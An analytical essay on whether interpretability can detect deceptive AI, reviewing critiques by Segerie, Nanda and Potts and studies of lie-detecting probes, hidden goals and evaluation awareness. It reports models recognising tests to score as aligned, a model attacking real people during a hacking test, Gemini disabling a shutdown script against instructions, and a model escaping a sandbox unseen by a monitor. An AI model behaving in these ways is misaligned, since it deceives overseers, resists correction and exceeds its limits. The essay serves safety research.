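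In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticized Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways in which interpretability might reduce risk. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, is a founding figure of *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network. Segerie argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, and that using it to detect deception was "out of reach". He cited Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer some means of combating deception, and judged that the field had reached level two.

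Segerie is especially critical of plans to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that only recognizes guns. Danger may also come from a combination of harmless parts. He also quotes Hubinger's point that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, just as a robot that cleans factories has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

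Scenario 5 partly escapes this last objection, because Christiano's method evaluates what a model would do if it believed such an opportunity had come. Segerie was friendlier to this scenario than his title suggests, calling relaxed adversarial training valid but very hard. His main worry was that developers would have to choose many settings by trial and error, which nobody should attempt on a powerful model that might already be deceptive.

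Richard Ngo doubts that myopic agents can be competitive, but he strongly disagreed with Segerie. He argued that people can rarely foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough. For example, he said, nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. He thought interpretability was worth pursuing simply because it was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. Segerie objected that someone could use the same argument to defend any line of research.

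Ngo's defense doesn't give much support to the seven scenarios either. He criticized alignment researchers for reasoning backward from the results they want, which is how Murphy arrived at his list. Ngo's defense does support a shorter part of the post, where Murphy argues that interpretability may lead to solutions nobody has imagined yet.

In a later review of his own post, Segerie said that "out of reach" was a little too strong, and that detecting deception was instead currently much simpler without interpretability. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, so he might have been wrong about listing features. He also largely withdrew his warning that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish. He praised a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues, who found unfamiliar chess concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. This suggests that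 people can learn at least some of the concepts an AI has discovered for itself.

But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He also described a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder on data without the trigger, he expects the autoencoder to show no sign of deception. Like ordinary testing, the tool would then depend on inputs the researchers already knew to try.

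Nanda himself became a critic in May 2025. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one, because a deceptive AI can fake its words more easily than its thoughts. He now thought that argument judged outside testing more strictly than interpretability. Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no independent record of a network's workings to check their explanations against. He loosely defined high reliability as perhaps a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he didn't expect human researchers using current approaches to achieve it on superintelligent systems. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarized his view as that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

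Of Nanda's points, the most serious for Murphy's scenarios is that proving a negative is much harder than finding an example. Researchers who find no circuitry for deception can't easily tell whether it is absent or they missed it. Murphy's scenarios mostly require proving a negative: that a model has no plans beyond the episode, no model of humans, or no belief that would make it misbehave. Nanda expects interpretability to be more useful for showing that a model is misaligned than for showing that it isn't.

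He did not recommend abandoning the field. He would use probes that need little compute as a first check, followed by ones that need more, and he values any method whose mistakes differ from those of the others. He also felt he could not predict what large numbers of advanced AIs might achieve if they worked on interpretability, so his view does not rule out Christiano's hope of automation.

Nanda was responding partly to Amodei, who in 2025 bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He compared it to an MRI scan. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Yudkowsky had raised the same timing problem. Amodei proposed that companies invest more in interpretability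 and that democracies use export controls on chips to gain a year or two.

Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even tools that met this ambitious goal would fall well short of the ones Murphy imagines, so Anthropic could achieve it without any of the seven scenarios coming true.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford interpretability researcher, answered the skeptics in August 2025 in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, so he thinks AI researchers shouldn't give up on neural networks. He also lists cases in which studying a network's internals led to better models.

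On safety, however, Potts concedes most of the skeptics' point. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behavior, and developers fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a probe. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behavior in the near term. He would still invest seriously in interpretability because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the models' situations become more adversarial.

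## What have experiments since 2022 shown?

The failures Potts expected had begun by the end of 2025, when one of Anthropic's behavioral tests stopped working and interpretability researchers partly repaired it.

### Models that recognize tests

When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them, so the drop did not mean Anthropic had solved alignment. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests *evaluation awareness*.

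Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to evaluation awareness, and subtracted it while the model worked. With this technique, called *steering*, the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8 percent. The steering only partly suppressed the awareness, so the real rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because interfering with a model's activity might cause some bad behavior as well as reveal it. Even so, developers learn more from the 8 percent result than from a 0 percent result that the model produced by trying to pass.

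This is close to part of scenario 7, because Lindsey's team changed one of the beliefs that Murphy wanted developers to match, though only for the length of a test. Murphy's guarantee would require showing that the model had no other way to tell a test from real use, and the team did not show this.

The experiment also resembles a very small version of scenario 5, done by hand for a single belief. Relaxed adversarial training would have to search over many beliefs and know where the model represents them.

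Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that might help locate a model's beliefs. Their "J++ lens" reads out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers. An earlier lens averaged measurements from many positions in a text, weighting them equally, although some contributed mostly noise. The new version groups similar activity, measures each group separately and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate facts that a model used in its reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The lens may also show that a model is using the concept of rain, but scenario 5 requires finding that the model believes it is raining.

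Newer Claude models act more often on their awareness of being tested. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reviewed each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

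cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behavior, either in which direction or by how much. The objection seems right. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can correct a test score as Lindsey's team corrected Sonnet's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

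Murphy's proposal of matching beliefs would remove the signal that a deceptive model relies on, while Anthropic leaves the signal in place and tries to produce a model that doesn't use it. Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Claude may notice a test but should behave the same way regardless. This approach is probably easier to combine with a capable model, but a deceptive model would have a strong incentive to fake this consistency.

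A security incident in July 2026 suggests that matching beliefs could also be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities when the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. Tests of models from other companies produced similar results.

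A deceptive model misbehaves because it recognizes that it has been deployed, whereas Mythos 5 apparently mistook real people for part of a test. A model that can't tell tests from real use is safe only if it also behaves well when it thinks nothing is real. But Mythos 5's stated belief may not have caused its attacks, because it also frequently attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Reading a model's belief correctly might therefore not be enough to predict what it does.

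### Lie detectors in new settings

Researchers have tested scenario 3 mostly with probes. They usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on pairs of examples in which the model's answer was identical and only the instructions made it honest or deceptive. On examples of the same kind, three probes scored 1.000 and the other two scored 0.996 and 0.948. In two new settings, the best scores were 0.992 on *AI Liar*, where the instructions again made the difference, and 0.706 on a set of role-playing scenarios, where the deception was in the answers themselves.

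The probes had probably learned to recognize contexts that call for lying more than lying itself. But model size may also matter. A 2025 probe by Nix Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, scored 0.964 on role-playing with Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion weights. The newer study suggests scale as a reason for the difference, because earlier work had found that larger models represent truth more clearly.

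AUROC doesn't show how many lies a detector would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. For a rough idea, suppose that the scores for lies and for honest answers form two bell curves of equal width. If the developers accept false alarms on 1 percent of honest answers, the share of lies they catch is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

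| Probe and setting | AUROC | Lies caught under this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2026 probe, AI Liar | 0.992 | About 86 percent |
| Apollo's probe, role-playing | 0.964 | About 59 percent |
| Best 2026 probe, role-playing | 0.706 | About 6 percent |

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the true shares could be quite different. But the calculation shows that a detector can have an AUROC above 0.96 and still miss two lies in five. Murphy thought that even 99 percent accuracy might be too low.

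*Rift* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that a probe built to detect deception in one family of small language models, Qwen, also detected it in two others, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, without any training on them. Different networks arrange their internal activity differently, so the researchers described each piece of activity by its similarity to 48 reference examples that all the models shared.

The signal also carried over to other prompt formats and languages. Prompts that asked for lies were longer than honest ones, averaging about 73 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 43, so the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length and repeated the language test. The signal remained. This supports Murphy's hope for a shared "neural tell" and is some evidence for universality. The models were all small, though, so the result offers little evidence on whether a probe built on weak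 models would work on a much stronger one. The lies were also prompted, and a model that lies to achieve its own goals may do it differently.

To check a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as lies or honest answers. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't have enough such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. An opossum playing dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that catches it might still miss strategic deception.

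Another difficulty is that role-play can be mistaken for dishonesty. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security breach that nobody else knows about. The president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention, with a calm face and a racing pulse, before assuring him that they were. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. The same ambiguity affects one of the scenarios Apollo's researchers used to test their probe, in which the model plays a stock trader who hides an illegal trade from the boss.

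A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to admit that it wasn't. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to admit the truth. If Gemini actually believed that it was Qwen, a lie detector would be right not to flag that claim as a lie.

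One possible solution is to look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Developers could then ask follow-up questions and check the answers, which is essentially Murphy's plan for scenario 3. Smith and colleagues find this promising but expect most of the same problems. Researchers would still have to know what the model believed and decide whether a line of fiction counts as false. Murphy's suggestion of training weak models to lie to one another doesn't avoid these problems either, because the models might only be learning to play a game.

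This also weakens scenario 4. Murphy's route from lie detection to myopia depends on a detector so reliable that a model's failure to disclose long-term plans is evidence that it has none. With today's probes, a model with long-term plans could deny them and have a fair chance of going undetected.

The same study provides some indirect evidence for Scenario 6. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of a given prompt most likely had. It commonly answered AI safety researcher or engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real users. A general-purpose model evidently infers a good deal about the people who write to it, and this probably helps it recognize tests. Preventing a model from modeling people would be a large change, and developers could make it more easily in a narrow scientific system than in a general assistant.

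### Hidden goals

In a 2025 experiment relevant to scenario 2, Samuel Marks and colleagues used fine-tuning (extra training on selected data) to give a model a hidden goal. Other researchers, who didn't know the goal, then tried to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats this as a direct test of whether people can understand what is going on inside a model, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the things sparse autoencoders have been useful for.

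This is better evidence that researchers can read a model's goals than anything Murphy had in 2022. But Marks and colleagues knew their model had a hidden goal because they had put it there. A developer inspecting a new model wouldn't know whether it had one, so failing to find one would prove much less, as Nanda argued about negative results. Nanda and his coauthors also warn that researchers who study models built for an experiment may be studying quirks that won't generalize.

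In another case, the same team explained an alarming action without interpretability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems in a computer terminal. When it learned that the system would shut it down before it had finished, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The team started with the method that took the least effort, reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

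This result supports Segerie's claim that people can often do better without interpretability, but it depended on the model writing down the reasoning that mattered. A model that hid its goals, or didn't need to write them down, would have to be studied another way.

### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse engineer neural networks completely, but by December 2025 it had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, test problems that stand in for the real goal. The team says near-complete reverse engineering still feels "far out of reach", though it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

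The team gives two reasons for the change: rapid AI progress had brought new opportunities and problems, and the team had reviewed the field's successes and failures. That review included its own work on sparse autoencoders, which it had pursued for much of 2024. The team measured how accurately the autoencoders could reproduce a model's activity with only a few features active. The scores improved, but nobody could say how good they had to be for the tool to be useful. The team had also predicted that probes built on sparse features would work better in new settings, but they mostly did not. On Sonnet's evaluation awareness, sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering. The team still values them for finding things researchers didn't know to look for.

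Richard Ngo replied in the comments that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for using them. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before inventing their theories, trying to predict how those theories would change the world while considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thought that much of the AI safety field had stopped even trying to do work that could solve misalignment, though he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of what he was criticizing. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

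A separate critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that measuring usefulness displaces understanding. Interpretability takes a lot of resources and has to compete with outside methods that need fewer. The projects that survive are therefore those that beat these methods on some metric, whether or not anyone learned from them how the model works.

This is a real risk, but the DeepMind team's failure with sparse autoencoders shows the opposite risk, that researchers can spend a year improving a score without learning much. A proxy task can also measure understanding, as the hidden-goal experiment does. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. It expects too many to do so anyway, because researchers enjoy that work most.

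Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the past year it moved toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new ways of describing how models think. It now concentrates on catching misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

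One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may soon catch less. He notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

AISI reached a similar conclusion the day before Lindsey's post appeared. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

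The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

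Those figures come from a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and they exclude the 64 percent of test runs in which the model refused to try. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by a code name, had a lower success rate, 32 percent. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

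These results strengthen the case for looking inside models, because the simpler alternative that researchers used to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown is getting weaker. They also make lie detectors harder to check. Researchers can most confidently label a model as deceptive when it writes down its intention to deceive, but this method counts all unwritten deception as honest.

The two laboratories' changes are stronger evidence about scenario 1 than about the others. Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible, and Lindsey's reasons concern urgent problems more than failure. But researchers at both companies have now put much of their effort into partial understanding that they can use soon. Amodei bet that interpretability would mature within five to ten years, and most of that time remains, though his company's interpretability team no longer focuses mainly on full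 understanding.
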